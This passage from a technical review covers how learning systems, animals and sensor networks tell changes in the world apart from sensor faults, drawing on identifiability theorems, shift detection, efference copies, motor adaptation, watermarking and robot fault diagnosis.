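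Other theorems concern how many environments are needed. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) shows that data from at least *d* environments identify a linear model with *d* hidden variables. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces this to a number proportional to the logarithm of *d* by letting each intervention disturb several variables. For every pair of hidden variables, some environment must disturb the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Nine suitably chosen environments meet this requirement for 100 variables. The theorem also requires an undisturbed environment and data at two noise levels, but the learner need not know which variables each intervention disturbs. The number of environments cannot grow more slowly than the logarithm of *d*, even if the learner observes every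 variable and knows which ones each intervention disturbs.

A learner comparing "before" with "after" has only two environments. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) criticizes earlier theorems for requiring at least 2*d* + 1 environments when *d* "style" variables vary, since many image-translation tasks have only two.

A more basic limitation is that Ng and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and *TRACE* (2026), which treats time series, all assume that *m* is the same in every environment, which rules out a channel change. If thermometer A acquired an offset between two environments, a learner relying on these theorems would attribute it to a change in the world. *TRACE* also recovers each hidden variable only up to an unknown increasing or decreasing function. Adding three degrees to every temperature is such a function, so the theorem does not determine absolute temperatures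 even if the channel is stable.

Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, let more vary. They model the readings as *X = ADZ*. The hidden components *Z* have the same distribution in every environment and may depend on one another in any way. The matrix *A*, which mixes the components into readings, also stays the same, while *D* multiplies each component by a factor specific to the environment. If these factors vary enough, the covariances of the readings identify the components up to order, scale and sign. The proof uses 5 environments for two components and 70 for five, but Xu and colleagues find that far fewer are often enough.

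*D* has two interpretations. In the brain-imaging example, a factor shows how active a region is in a particular person. In the example of data from several hospitals, the factors can reflect how each hospital calibrates its devices. The theorem recovers how the factors differ between environments, but someone has to know from other information whether a factor of 2 describes the brain or the scanner. The method would also miss an offset like thermometer A's, because adding a constant to every reading leaves the covariances unchanged.

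### Measurement shift and prevalence shift

In a measurement shift, the measuring process *m* changes while the distribution of *L* stays the same. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) introduces the term for shifts that one can repair by restoring the features a model used before, without learning new ones. Its examples include changes in lighting and weather. Fog is a change in the world, but it affects a car's pedestrian recognition system the way a change of camera would.

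The repair stores a histogram of each of the model's features before deployment. When the images change, it adjusts the part of the model that extracts features until the new histograms match the old ones. Applied to thermometer A, this would subtract three degrees, which is correct if the thermometer has an offset but erases the warming if the room has warmed. Matching the histograms also does not guarantee that each image produces its old features again, because a relabelling such as 40 − *L* can leave a histogram unchanged.

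Prevalence shift concerns a class label *Y*, such as whether a patient is ill. The proportions *P(Y)* change, while *P(X|Y)*, the distribution of readings within each class, stays fixed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) defines it this way. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) wrongly defines it as a shift in which *P(Y|X)* stays fixed.

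For example, the window sensor's error rates, *P(X|Y)*, stay the same when the window goes from being open 10 per cent of the time to 30 per cent. But the probability that an "open" report is correct, *P(Y|X)*, rises from 50 per cent (9 of every 18 reports) to 79 per cent (27 of every 34). The method that Roschewitz and colleagues tested on X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs does use the right assumption. It resamples the old images class by class to match the estimated new proportions, which leaves the appearance of each class unchanged, and then checks for remaining differences.

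Both papers also classify a change of scanner as covariate shift, in which *P(X)* changes but *P(Y|X)* does not. However, a measurement shift can also change *P(Y|X)*. Suppose *X* is a thermometer reading and *Y* is whether there is frost. If the thermometer is accurate, a reading of 2 °C means there is no frost, but if it reads three degrees too high, the same reading means the air is at −1 °C, cold enough for frost.

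### Testing each sensor against the others

An intruder who replays yesterday's readings from a sensor leaves no trace in that sensor's distribution. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, therefore test whether each sensor still has the same relation to the others. If *p* is the old distribution and *q* the new one, the null hypothesis for sensor *j* is

*q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)* for all values of *x₋ⱼ*,

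where *x₋ⱼ* stands for the readings of every other sensor. The method estimates both conditional distributions and averages the distance between them. It then compares the result with distances computed from random samples of the pooled old and new data, which show how large a distance chance alone would produce.

Suppose two sensors' readings each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Once we know the second sensor's reading, the variance of the first is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If someone replays old data on the first sensor, each sensor's own distribution stays the same, but the second no longer helps to predict the first, so the conditional variance rises from 0.19 to 1.

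The second sensor's conditional variance also rises from 0.19 to 1. Replaying the second sensor instead would have produced the same joint distribution, so no test on these two sensors can identify which one was replayed.

A third sensor helps identify the faulty one. If all three pairs have a correlation of 0.9, each sensor's variance given the other two is about 0.15. If an intruder replays old readings from the first sensor, its conditional variance rises to 1, while those of the others rise only to 0.19, because each can still be predicted from the other. All three conditional distributions have changed, so a significant change in one of them does not identify the faulty sensor. Kulinski and colleagues therefore pick the sensor with the largest change. But if the intruder replays the first two sensors together, keeping the relation between them, the third sensor shows the largest change,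 and their method wrongly picks it.

The researchers simulated 25 sensors linked in four different patterns and tried to find the one sensor whose readings were replayed. The table gives averages over the four patterns for their best method, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the data. Mutual information measures how much the other sensors reveal about the replayed one. For a pair of Gaussian variables, a value of 0.2 is comparable to a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6, and a value of 0.01 is comparable to a correlation between 0.1 and 0.15.

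| Mutual information | Share of alarms that were real and named the right sensor | Share of attacks detected and correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

A test that looked at each sensor's distribution separately located almost none of the attacks correctly at any level. The Gaussian method took only 0.044 seconds per test because one calculation covers all the sensors. This works because the slope of the joint log density with respect to *xⱼ* equals the slope of sensor *j*'s conditional log density.

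Locating three replayed sensors was harder. At a mutual information of 0.2, the method found between 50 and 81 per cent of them, depending on how the sensors were linked. When every sensor was linked to every other, enlarging the window from 200 to 1,000 samples raised the share of attacked sensors found from 21 to 76 per cent, but lowered the share of alarms that were real from 87 to 60 per cent.

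Kulinski and colleagues then simulated attacks by replaying sensor readings in three real data sets, which covered household energy use, gas sensors in a home, and COVID-19 deaths in ten US states. With the readings in their original order, the method raised an alarm on every test because the data drifted naturally. When the researchers adjusted the threshold for this drift, the method detected 9 per cent of the attacks in the energy data, 2 per cent in the gas data and none in the COVID-19 data. After they shuffled the readings in time, which removed the drift but kept the relations between sensors, detection rose to 96, 100 and 83 per cent. A more flexible density model detected 63 per cent of the attacks in the unshuffled energy data but located only 4 per cent of the attacked sensors.

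The test assumes that some sensors are clean and that no sensor's value causes another's. It also cannot show whether a relation broke because of a change in the sensors or a change in the world. For example, thermometers in adjoining rooms may stop varying together because someone has replayed old data on one of them or closed the door between the rooms.

### Attributing a shift to one mechanism

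A causal graph separates the door from the thermometer, if the learner can observe enough of it. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, split the joint distribution of all the variables into one factor for each, its distribution given its direct causes. They call these factors mechanisms and ask which of them has changed. For a room temperature *T* and a reading *R*, the graph is *T → R*, and

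*P(T, R) = P(T) · P(R|T)*.

A change in *P(T)* is a world change, and a change in *P(R|T)* is a channel change. The learner needs values of *T* from before and after the change, for instance from a trusted reference thermometer, to estimate both factors. If *T* is hidden, the relabelling ambiguity returns.

Budhathoki and colleagues measure the total change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how poorly the old distribution fits the new data. This total is the sum of the divergences of the individual mechanisms. Suppose the room's average temperature rises by one degree and the thermometer starts reading one degree too high. If the standard deviation is 1 for the room's temperature and 0.5 for the thermometer's noise, the room contributes 1²/(2 × 1²) = 0.5 and the thermometer 1²/(2 × 0.5²) = 2. The thermometer therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the divergence, although each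 change raised the average reading by one degree. A mechanism can have a large share merely because it used to vary little.

When we explain a change in the average reading instead, the amount we attribute to each cause can depend on the order in which we apply the changes. Suppose the room's average temperature rises from 20 to 22 degrees and the thermometer's gain rises from 1 to 1.1, so the average reading rises from 20 to 24.2. If we apply the room's change first, the room adds 2 degrees and the gain adds 2.2. If we apply the gain's change first, the gain adds 2 and the room adds 2.2. The researchers use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over all orders. In this example, each cause contributes 2.1 degrees.

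*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares Shapley values with a method that applies the changes in causal order, which would assign 2 degrees to the room and 2.2 to the thermometer. Shapley values require estimates for 2^(*K*+1) combinations of changes, while the causal-order method requires only *K*. With *K* = 10, that is 2,048 estimates compared with 10.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to attribute a drop in a model's accuracy to changes in causal mechanisms. A mechanism receives zero if it has not changed or if its change never affects accuracy. The method would therefore not report a broken sensor that the model ignores.

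Budhathoki and colleagues assume that the graph is correct and that only its mechanisms change. If an electrician connected thermometer B's display to thermometer A, the graph would change, so the method would not apply. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still describes the method as requiring the assumed graph to be correct.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not need a detailed causal graph. It first tests whether a change in *P(X)* or in *P(Y|X)* has made a model much worse for any sizeable subgroup. If so, it tests whether a change involving only a few variables could explain the damage. The method requires known outcomes *Y* from after the change. It also does not separate changes in the world from changes in the channel, since the offset thermometer in the frost example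 changes both *P(X)* and *P(Y|X)* while the weather stays the same. The second test flags every explanation it fails to reject, so a small data set can leave many candidates, and a human expert has to check which is the real cause.

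## Using one's own movements as the test

A learner that can move can cause changes in its sensor readings instead of only waiting for them. Because it knows when and how it moved, it can check whether the readings respond as they should.

### Changes that a movement can undo

In 1895 the mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how a mind with only its sensations and motor commands could arrive at the idea of space. *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2012) summarizes his answer. A change in sensation is external if it arrives without a motor command, and compensable if some motor command brings the original sensation back. Poincaré called a change that is both external and compensable a displacement. If a cup slides to the left, we can turn our eyes to the left to bring it back to the middle of our view. If the cup turns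 from white to red, no movement we make will bring back the white. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) calls a change like this, which does not involve position, a state change.

An agent can count the dimensions of the space around it by finding how many kinds of outside change its own movements can undo. Laflaquière and colleagues simulated a head with two eyes, surrounded by three lights that moved on a sphere. Moving the head and eyes could change the sensations in 9 independent ways, moving the lights could change them in 6, and moving everything could change them in 12. Since 9 + 6 is three more than 12, three of these ways must be common to the agent and the lights. They are the three rotations of the head, which can undo a matching rotation of the lights. A simple linear method estimated the numbers well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree, but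 became steadily worse for larger ones.

Faulty sensors fit awkwardly into this scheme. *Discovering space* treats an agent's change to the sensitivity of its own sensor as a state change, and holds that the environment cannot produce the same effect, but sometimes it can. In the simulated head, each light-sensitive cell responds in proportion to its sensitivity and in inverse proportion to the square of a light's distance. Doubling the sensitivity of one eye would therefore change that eye's response exactly as much as bringing every light to 71 per cent of its former distance. The other eye's response would change only if the lights had moved.

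A sensor slipping in its mount counts as a displacement, meaning a change that the robot can undo by moving. If something knocks a robot's camera five degrees to the left, the picture shifts as though the whole scene had turned five degrees to the right, and the robot can restore the old picture by turning the camera back. Testing whether a movement can undo a change separates changes of position from other changes, but both kinds can come from the world or from the sensor.

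### Learning the difference from scratch

Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, simulated an agent that had to discover that anything existed outside it. Its one motor rotated a sensor that measured the distance to a wall. The agent moved at random, and occasionally the wall jumped to another of 15 positions. Each wall position gives a different curve of distance against motor angle. As the agent moves, its readings stay on one curve and shift to another only when the wall moves.

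The program sorted the pairs of angle and distance into 430 small clusters and counted how often each cluster followed another. It then looked for groups of clusters with frequent transitions among them, and these groups matched the positions of the wall. The agent could then attribute a jump between groups to an external change, because its motor could not produce one. Some readings fit as many as three wall positions, but the program assigned each such reading to only one.

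The method works only if the wall moves less often than the agent does. Otherwise jumps between curves are as common as steps along a curve, and the groups disappear. The method also has no separate category for a changed sensor. If the distance sensor developed an offset, its readings would fall on a new curve, which the agent could record as a sixteenth position of the wall.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, found a similar limit with a neural network that learned to predict what a sensor would read after a movement. They ran it 50 times in a simple grid world and 50 times with a simulated camera on an arm in a room. When the surroundings shifted during every movement, the network's internal map of the sensor's positions was arbitrary in the grid world and only roughly right in the room, where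 the walls gave some clues. When the surroundings stayed still, the map placed neighbouring positions next to each other. When the surroundings shifted only between movements, the map also reproduced the distances between positions accurately. Robots that learn about their sensors from raw data rely on the same kind of regularity.

### Subtracting one's own movement

When an eye moves, the image sweeps across the retina even if nothing outside has moved. Physiologists use the term reafference for sensory input that an animal causes by its own actions. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) describes how animals discount this input. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy of the command, called the efference copy, to the circuits that process sensation. These circuits subtract the input that the movement should cause,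 and the animal treats the remainder as coming from outside. Even a worm, which withdraws when something touches its skin, does not withdraw from touch caused by its own crawling.

Suppose a fly turns 10 degrees to the right. If movement to the right is positive, the image should move by −10 degrees. A normal eye registers −10, and subtracting the expected movement gives −10 − (−10) = 0, so the fly detects no movement outside. If the scene also turned 4 degrees to the right, the eye would register −6, and the remainder would be −6 − (−10) = 4, which is the scene's own movement.

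Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees and held it there with wax. As Vallortigara recounts, the fly circled, clockwise or anticlockwise apparently at random, but moved fairly normally in darkness. An upside-down eye exchanges left and right, so a turn of 10 degrees to the right moves the image by +10. The fly still expects −10, and subtracting that from the actual movement leaves 10 − (−10) = 20, as if the scene were turning 20 degrees to the right. Flies turn to follow a moving scene, so the fly turns further to the right, which increases the error. Roger Sperry independently made similar observations in fish with surgically inverted eyes.

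In the notation *o = g(s; c)*, the fly predicts its readings with *c* fixed at its value for an upright head. Subtracting this prediction from the actual readings separates what the fly caused from what it did not, but only if the geometry of the sensor stays the same. If *c* changes, the fly attributes the effect to the world.

The fly's readings do contain evidence of the change. In a still scene, the remainder is zero whenever the fly rests and twice the size of its turn whenever it moves. A scene that was really turning would rarely match the fly's commands so exactly. An animal could discover that something about itself had changed by checking whether its errors were correlated with its commands. It still could not be sure that the fault lay in its eyes, because muscles that turned it the wrong way would produce the same sweep of the image.

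### How people divide an error between body and world

If a stone falls short, the stone may be heavier or the arm weaker than the thrower thought. Berniker and Kording, in *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization*, point out that these explanations call for different corrections. The thrower should correct for a heavier stone with either hand, but only when throwing that stone, and for a weaker arm with any object, but only when using that arm. Experimenters can therefore change the hand or the object and measure how much of the correction carries over. The problem has the same form as the thermometer's, with one error and two unknowns, although the arm lies between a command and its effect rather than in the observation channel.

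Berniker and Kording's model assigns more of an error to whatever the person is less certain about. In the simplest case, the error is the sum of a body error with variance *v_b* and a world error with variance *v_w*, and the best estimate of the body's share is

*v_b / (v_b + v_w)*.

The full model simulates an arm and updates many of its properties at once. It has one adjustable number, the ratio of uncertainty about the world to uncertainty about the body, which the researchers set to 0.4. If that were the ratio of the two variances in the simple case, 1/1.4, or 71 per cent, of the error would be attributed to the body.

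Berniker and Kording compared the model with published experiments. In one, people learned to reach accurately in a rotating room, then used the other arm after the room had stopped. The model reproduced their paths with a typical error of 3.8 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for a version that attributed errors only to the body and 10.0 mm for one that attributed them only to the world. The advantage was much smaller when the disturbance was a weight attached to the arm. The full model's error was then 16.5 mm, compared with 23.5 mm for the body-only version and 17.3 mm for the world-only version. In several experiments, learning did not carry over from the non-dominant hand to the dominant one. The model could explain this with a lower ratio, such as 0.1, for the non-dominant hand. A lower ratio is plausible because people know this hand less well, but the researchers chose the value after the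 result was known.

Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task*, measured the division between body and object within one task. Thirty students carried a cup to a target with their right hands. The cup weighed 220 grams, 120 of them water. After three to five trials, a pump emptied the cup. A student who still expected a full cup used too much force, so the cup rose above its usual path. The researchers used this rise to work out how much of the learned weight had carried over to a different hand or an identical second cup.

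| What changed | Participants | Share of the learned weight that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and cup | 11 | 16% |
| Hand only | 19 | 41% |
| Cup only | 19 | 74% |

Subtracting the 16 per cent that carried over even when both hand and cup changed leaves 24 per cent tied to the cup and 57 per cent tied to the hand. This assumes that the two groups of students were alike. The students knew that the cups were identical and could see the water level change. The weight was entirely in the cup, yet more of the learning was tied to the hand. This does not necessarily mean that their brains had registered a weaker arm, since a hand may just repeat the force it used last.

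Results are less consistent in experiments where a robot handle pushes against the hand. Kong and colleagues report that the after-effects are small once people let go of the handle, which suggests that people mostly blame the robot. They suggest that people blame a robot more readily than a cup because few people have used a robot. Berniker and Kording, however, describe the after-effects in one such study as large, and cite them in support of their model.

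### Slow and sudden changes

The speed of a change may also affect whether people attribute it to themselves or to the object. Fercho and Baugh (2014), in *It's too quick to blame myself*, asked 39 people to lift a small black cube 90 times while its weight rose from 400 to about 570 grams. For 20 of them, the cube became about 4 per cent heavier after every ten lifts, and none reported noticing. For the other 19, the weight rose all at once halfway through. Everyone then lifted a larger red cube ten times.

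In the first three of these lifts, the gradual group applied about 1 newton more force at the moment when the force was rising fastest (*p* = 0.044). The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, and close to the 0.83 newtons expected if the group had carried over the whole increase in weight. By the last three lifts, the difference had disappeared. Fercho and Baugh conclude that people attribute slow changes to themselves and sudden ones to the object. They acknowledge that the slow change also caused smaller errors, which people did not notice, so the speed of the change may not explain the result.

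Berniker and Kording (2011), in *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings*, found a similar division in a simulation. Their model always updates its estimate of the body, but updates its estimate of the world only when the errors suggest a large outside disturbance. When a disturbance built up gradually, the early errors went into the body estimate, and the world estimate ended up little more than half as large as after a sudden disturbance.

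The two accounts differ on which kind of learning lasts. The model stores its estimate of the world for later use, while its estimate of the body changes and fades quickly. Fercho and Baugh link changes in the self to a slow process with longer-lasting effects, although the difference they measured disappeared within ten lifts. On either account, people are likely to mistake a slow drift in the world for a change in themselves.

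### When the senses are at fault

Prism glasses alter the observation channel itself, for example by shifting the view 10 degrees to the right. In the usual experiment, described in *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* (Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea, 2018), the wearer at first points too far to the right and then learns to point accurately. Once the glasses come off, the wearer points too far to the left. This after-effect suggests that the wearer has recalibrated something. Petitet and colleagues compare the wearer to a shooter whose rifle has a misaligned sight, who can either aim to one side of the target or realign the sight.

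Two further tests show which sense has shifted. To test vision, experimenters ask people to say when a moving light is straight ahead. To test the sense of where the arm is, they blindfold people and ask them to point straight ahead. Both senses shift, and several studies found that the two shifts add up to the whole error people make when pointing without seeing the result.

The prisms had altered only vision, so a perfect diagnosis would have corrected only vision. Petitet and colleagues report that the felt position of the arm shifts more than vision does when people can see their hand during the movement, and that vision shifts more when they can only feel the hand. People therefore partly recalibrate a sense that was working properly. After-effects become more stable the longer people wear the prisms, even after their pointing has stopped improving. This makes sense if the brain takes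 long exposure as evidence of a lasting change.

People are much better at telling a false display from their own movement errors. In *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning*, Kim, Chua and Hu (2025) asked 16 adults to reach for a target while watching a cursor in place of their hidden hand. On some reaches the computer rotated the cursor's path by 2 or 4 degrees, about as much as a hand strays by chance. On the next reach, people corrected for 60 per cent of the imposed rotation but only 2 per cent of their own error, a correction not distinguishable from zero.

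Suppose the hand strays 1 degree to the right and the computer adds 2, so that the cursor is 3 degrees off. The next reach shifts to the left by about 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 degrees. If the efference copy described only the intended movement, it would predict a cursor on the target, and all 3 degrees would seem to come from outside. Kim and colleagues infer that the copy must include the random error in the command. In their model, the correction is

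*p · K · z*,

where *z* is the observed rotation and *p* is the probability that something outside disturbed the reach. *K* lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when vision is more precise or when the person expects larger disturbances.

This model fitted all 16 people better than three earlier models did. In one of the three, from *Perceptual error based on Bayesian cue combination drives implicit motor adaptation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people adapt to bring the perceived position of the hand back to the target. Kim and colleagues object that such a model also predicts that people will correct for the hand's own random errors, which they hardly did.

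Kong and colleagues, by contrast, describe a model in which people update their movements only for errors with internal causes. The conflict is partly about words, since Kim and colleagues use "internal error" to mean random noise in a single command, whereas Kong and colleagues mean a mistaken estimate of one's own body, which may last. But in another of the three earlier models, people do correct the errors they believe they caused. Its designers tested errors of about 4 to 58 degrees, while Kim and colleagues imposed none larger than 4, so each model may hold only over the range of errors it was tested on.

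### Adding a known signal to the commands

In the cursor experiment, the hand's random errors act as a test signal, because an accurate display should reproduce every one of them. Engineers can also create such a signal deliberately. In physical watermarking, a controller adds a small random signal to its commands, records it, and checks that the sensor readings reflect it.

Take again the room that keeps half its warmth each hour while its heater adds 10 degrees. Each hour the controller now adds a further random amount *Δ*, with mean zero and variance *q*. The thermometer's residual, *r = y′ − 0.5y − 10*, should equal *Δ* plus any other disturbance. A simple test statistic is

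*E* = (average of *Δ · r*) / *q*.

Disturbances unrelated to *Δ* average out over many hours, so *E* approaches 1 if the thermometer and heater are working.

| What happens | *E* over a long period |
|---|---|
| An unknown heat source warms the room | 1 |
| The thermometer acquires an offset | 1 |
| The thermometer freezes, or someone replays its old readings | 0 |
| The thermometer's gain doubles | 2 |
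| The thermometer's gain halves, or the heater loses half its power | 0.5 |

Replayed readings would satisfy the ordinary parity equation, but they contain an old signal instead of the current one. The test cannot distinguish a thermometer with half its gain from a heater with half its power, because both produce readings that follow *y′ = 0.5y + 0.5(10 + Δ)*. The fly has the same difficulty telling inverted eyes from muscles that turn it the wrong way.

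The controller can also distinguish better insulation from a new heat source by how quickly added warmth fades, even when both produce the same steady temperature. After one hour, half of an extra degree remains if the room keeps half its warmth, but 0.6 of a degree remains if better insulation has raised that share to 0.6.

Suppose draughts change the temperature each hour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the signal has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, and both are normally distributed. After 100 hours, *E* is about 1 ± 0.22 for an accurate thermometer and 0 ± 0.19 for replayed readings. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would be wrong about one time in a hundred in either case.

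Another test includes *Δ* in the prediction, squares each remaining error and divides the result by the error's expected variance, which is 0.25 here. These values average 1 for a working thermometer. Replayed readings contain the old signal and lack the new one, so the average rises to 1 + 2*q*/0.25 = 1.72.

The signal makes the room's temperature less steady. Draughts alone give the temperature a variance of 0.25 / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33, and the signal raises this to 0.45, so the standard deviation rises from 0.58 to 0.67 degrees. Halving the size of the signal cuts the added variance to a quarter, but the controller then needs roughly three times as many hours for an equally reliable test based on *E*.

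An intruder who can read the commands can add the correct echo to false readings. The test also assumes that the heater affects the thermometer only by warming the room. If hot air blows straight onto the thermometer, the echo may still appear while the rest of the room stays cold. An agent that can act on its own sensors could also produce an echo without warming the room.

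## Experiments with robots and sensor networks

A network of sensors on a mountainside can't move to test its instruments, and often nobody knows the equations that govern what it measures. It can still learn how its sensors' readings normally vary together and detect when those relationships break down. Alippi and colleagues designed a system that uses the pattern of broken relationships to distinguish sensor faults, changes in the environment and model error. They report that earlier systems for sensor networks generally could not tell sensor faults from changes in the environment.

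### How the system finds a cause

The system first selects pairs of sensors whose readings correlate above 0.5 at some time lag. For each pair, it fits a linear formula that predicts one sensor's reading from both sensors' recent readings. It keeps refitting the formula to the latest stretch of data, producing a series of coefficients. A hidden Markov model, which describes a series as moving among a few typical conditions, learns which coefficients are normal for that pair.

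When the new coefficients become too improbable, the system raises an alarm for the pair. A fault in either sensor, a change in the environment or a poor model could have caused the alarm, so the system examines all the other relations. It sorts them into those that involve the first sensor of the pair, those that involve the second and those that involve neither. For each group, it averages how well the relations still fit and compares the average with a threshold. These thresholds are more sensitive than the one for alarms, so a group can count as weakened before any relation in it has raised an alarm.

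Suppose thermometers A, B, C and D hang in different parts of a hall and the readings of all six pairs are correlated. Then the relation between A and B breaks.

| The other five relations | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A–C and A–D weaken, the rest hold | Fault in A |
| B–C and B–D weaken, the rest hold | Fault in B |
| C–D weakens, along with the others | Change in the environment |
| All five hold | Model error in the A–B relation |

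The table follows the paper's explanation. Its printed pseudocode reverses the test for model error, apparently by mistake.

The system monitors how the thermometers' readings relate to one another. If the whole hall warms from 20 to 23 °C and all four thermometers follow, these relations stay the same and no alarm sounds. The system detects an event in the hall only if it changes how the temperatures are related. For example, a new ventilation system might do this by moving heat from one end of the hall to the other.

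A draught beside thermometer A would weaken only A's relations, so the system would report a fault in an accurate thermometer. Conversely, if A and C fail together, the relation C–D weakens, and the system wrongly reports a change in the environment. This second mistake is less likely in a large network. If 20 sensors are all correlated with one another, 153 relations involve neither member of the pair that raised the alarm, and a second faulty sensor affects only 17 of them.

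### Detecting a change

Alippi and colleagues first tested detection alone, using two simulated signals and averaging over 250 runs. They changed the coefficients that linked the signals by 3 to 10 per cent. They compared their method with a parity equation that raised an alarm when its prediction error exceeded the largest error in healthy data. The table gives the results for sudden changes of 3 per cent.

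| Standard deviation of noise | False alarms, new system | Missed changes, new system | False alarms, parity equation | Missed changes, parity equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 33.8% |
| 0.02 | 2.8% | 8.6% | 0% | 53.5% |
| 0.04 | 8.5% | 7.5% | 2.6% | 53.5% |
| 0.07 | 9.8% | 8.5% | 13.4% | 54.3% |
| 0.1 | 12.3% | 6.9% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

The new system detected every change of 5 per cent or more, while the parity equation still missed between 28 and 52 per cent of them. The new system also raised its alarms sooner, after 8 to 16 samples compared with 31 to 63. But at the three lowest noise levels it raised more false alarms, so part of its advantage there may come from a more sensitive threshold. At the two highest noise levels, it detected changes better and also raised fewer false alarms.

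The researchers also injected eight faults, one at a time, into simulated data from Barcelona's water network. The system detected all eight without a false alarm, six of them within 12 samples. The other two, both negative offsets, took 34 and 56 samples, and the parity equation missed both.

### Identifying the cause

Alippi and colleagues tested whether the system could identify the cause of a change by simulating 20 sensors, with the readings of ten driving those of the other ten. They represented a change in the environment by altering all ten links by the same percentage, and a fault by multiplying one sensor's readings by a factor between 1.01 and 1.1. The system recognised 90 to 98 per cent of the environmental changes and every fault, and it always identified the faulty sensor. A simpler method, which reports an environmental change only when at least half the sensors detect a change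 at the same time, recognised 25 to 37 per cent of the environmental changes.

These simulated causes fit the system's assumptions exactly, because one altered every link and the other altered a single sensor. The simulation included no local events or simultaneous faults, and the field data fit the assumptions less closely.

Three units in the Alps monitored a rock face for signs of collapse. From August to October 2011, each sent hourly readings from a clinometer, which measures tilt, and a thermometer. A communication problem at the gateway, which relays data from all the units, froze every reading for about 100 hours, and the system reported a change in the environment. Alippi and colleagues count this report as correct because the problem affected all the units, and write that not much more can be done.

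But nothing on the mountain had changed, so this was a channel change. The researchers propose removing a faulty sensor and estimating its values from the others, but they propose retraining the whole system after a change in the environment. Here, the wrong diagnosis would have meant retraining it on frozen data. A separate check for constant values would have caught this fault, but it would have missed a gateway that added the same offset to every reading.

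Six units at Heron Island, on the Great Barrier Reef, measured temperature every five minutes in February and March 2009. A category 4 cyclone, which was independently recorded, struck on 9 March. The system reported a temporary change in the environment about 100 samples, or eight hours, after the cyclone arrived. The delay is plausible, because the Australian Institute of Marine Science found that the cyclone had no immediate effect on air temperature. This is good evidence that the system can recognise a large natural event, but it is a single event that affected the whole area.

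### Robots with injected faults

Knowing which sensors share equipment can help diagnose a fault like the one at the gateway. In *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Autonomous Systems*, Khalastchi, Kalech and Rokach give their program a list of the components each sensor depends on. In a light aircraft, for example, the altimeter depends on the system that measures outside air pressure, while the GPS receiver depends only on the electrical system.

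When a sensor's reading freezes or drifts, the program compares it with sensors that were recently correlated with it but rely on different components. If any of them shows the same pattern, the program does not report a fault. For example, an altimeter and a GPS receiver should both show a rising altitude when the aircraft climbs. The program reports a fault if none of the other sensors shows the same pattern and at least one shows a different pattern.

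Some correlations between sensors are accidental, so before the method declares a suspected sensor faulty, it has to check whether another sensor shows that the suspected one is working. While an aircraft waits on the runway, its altimeter and heading indicator both give steady readings, so they look correlated. At take-off, the altitude rises and the heading stays the same. The method would then conclude that the altimeter was faulty if the GPS had not already shown that it was working.

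In 16 simulated flights with four to six instrument failures each, the program detected every failure, with a false-alarm rate of 0.028. Without the map of components, the false-alarm rate was close to 1, because the program treated every climb or period of level flight as suspicious. On a laboratory robot, the program found 25 of 26 injected faults. It missed the other because a correlated sensor happened to show the same pattern, so the program concluded that the faulty sensor was working.

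The program also estimates the probability that a shared component has failed, based on the fraction of its dependent sensors that look suspicious. When only the attitude indicator failed, the program estimated a 0.8 probability that the vacuum system behind it was at fault, although that system was working. The map would not have solved the problem in the Alps either. If every sensor depends on one gateway, the readings from one sensor can't be used to judge whether another is faulty, so the program reports nothing.

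Khalastchi and Kalech (2018) describe a later version in *A sensor-based approach for fault detection and diagnosis for robotic systems*. They tested it on a physical robot, a commercial drone and a new public data set in which a reading may be wrong only in its context. This version was significantly more accurate than three competing methods.

A robot's machinery can also fail in ways that look like sensor faults. Balaban and colleagues studied an actuator in which a motor turns a screw to move a nut along it. Damage to the screw's surface increases friction and heats the nut, so the nut's thermometer reads higher, as it would if it had an offset. But the damage also makes the motor work harder and heat up, which an offset does not, so measuring the motor's temperature with a second thermometer can distinguish the two faults.

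The researchers introduced real mechanical damage and added four kinds of sensor fault to the recorded data. They trained neural networks at a low load and tested them at a load about twice as high. The networks confused sensor faults with mechanical faults in less than 2 per cent of cases. More often, they detected a fault but couldn't identify it. This happened in up to 16 per cent of cases when the drift was slow, 18 per cent when the offset was small and 29 per cent when the gain was nearly correct.

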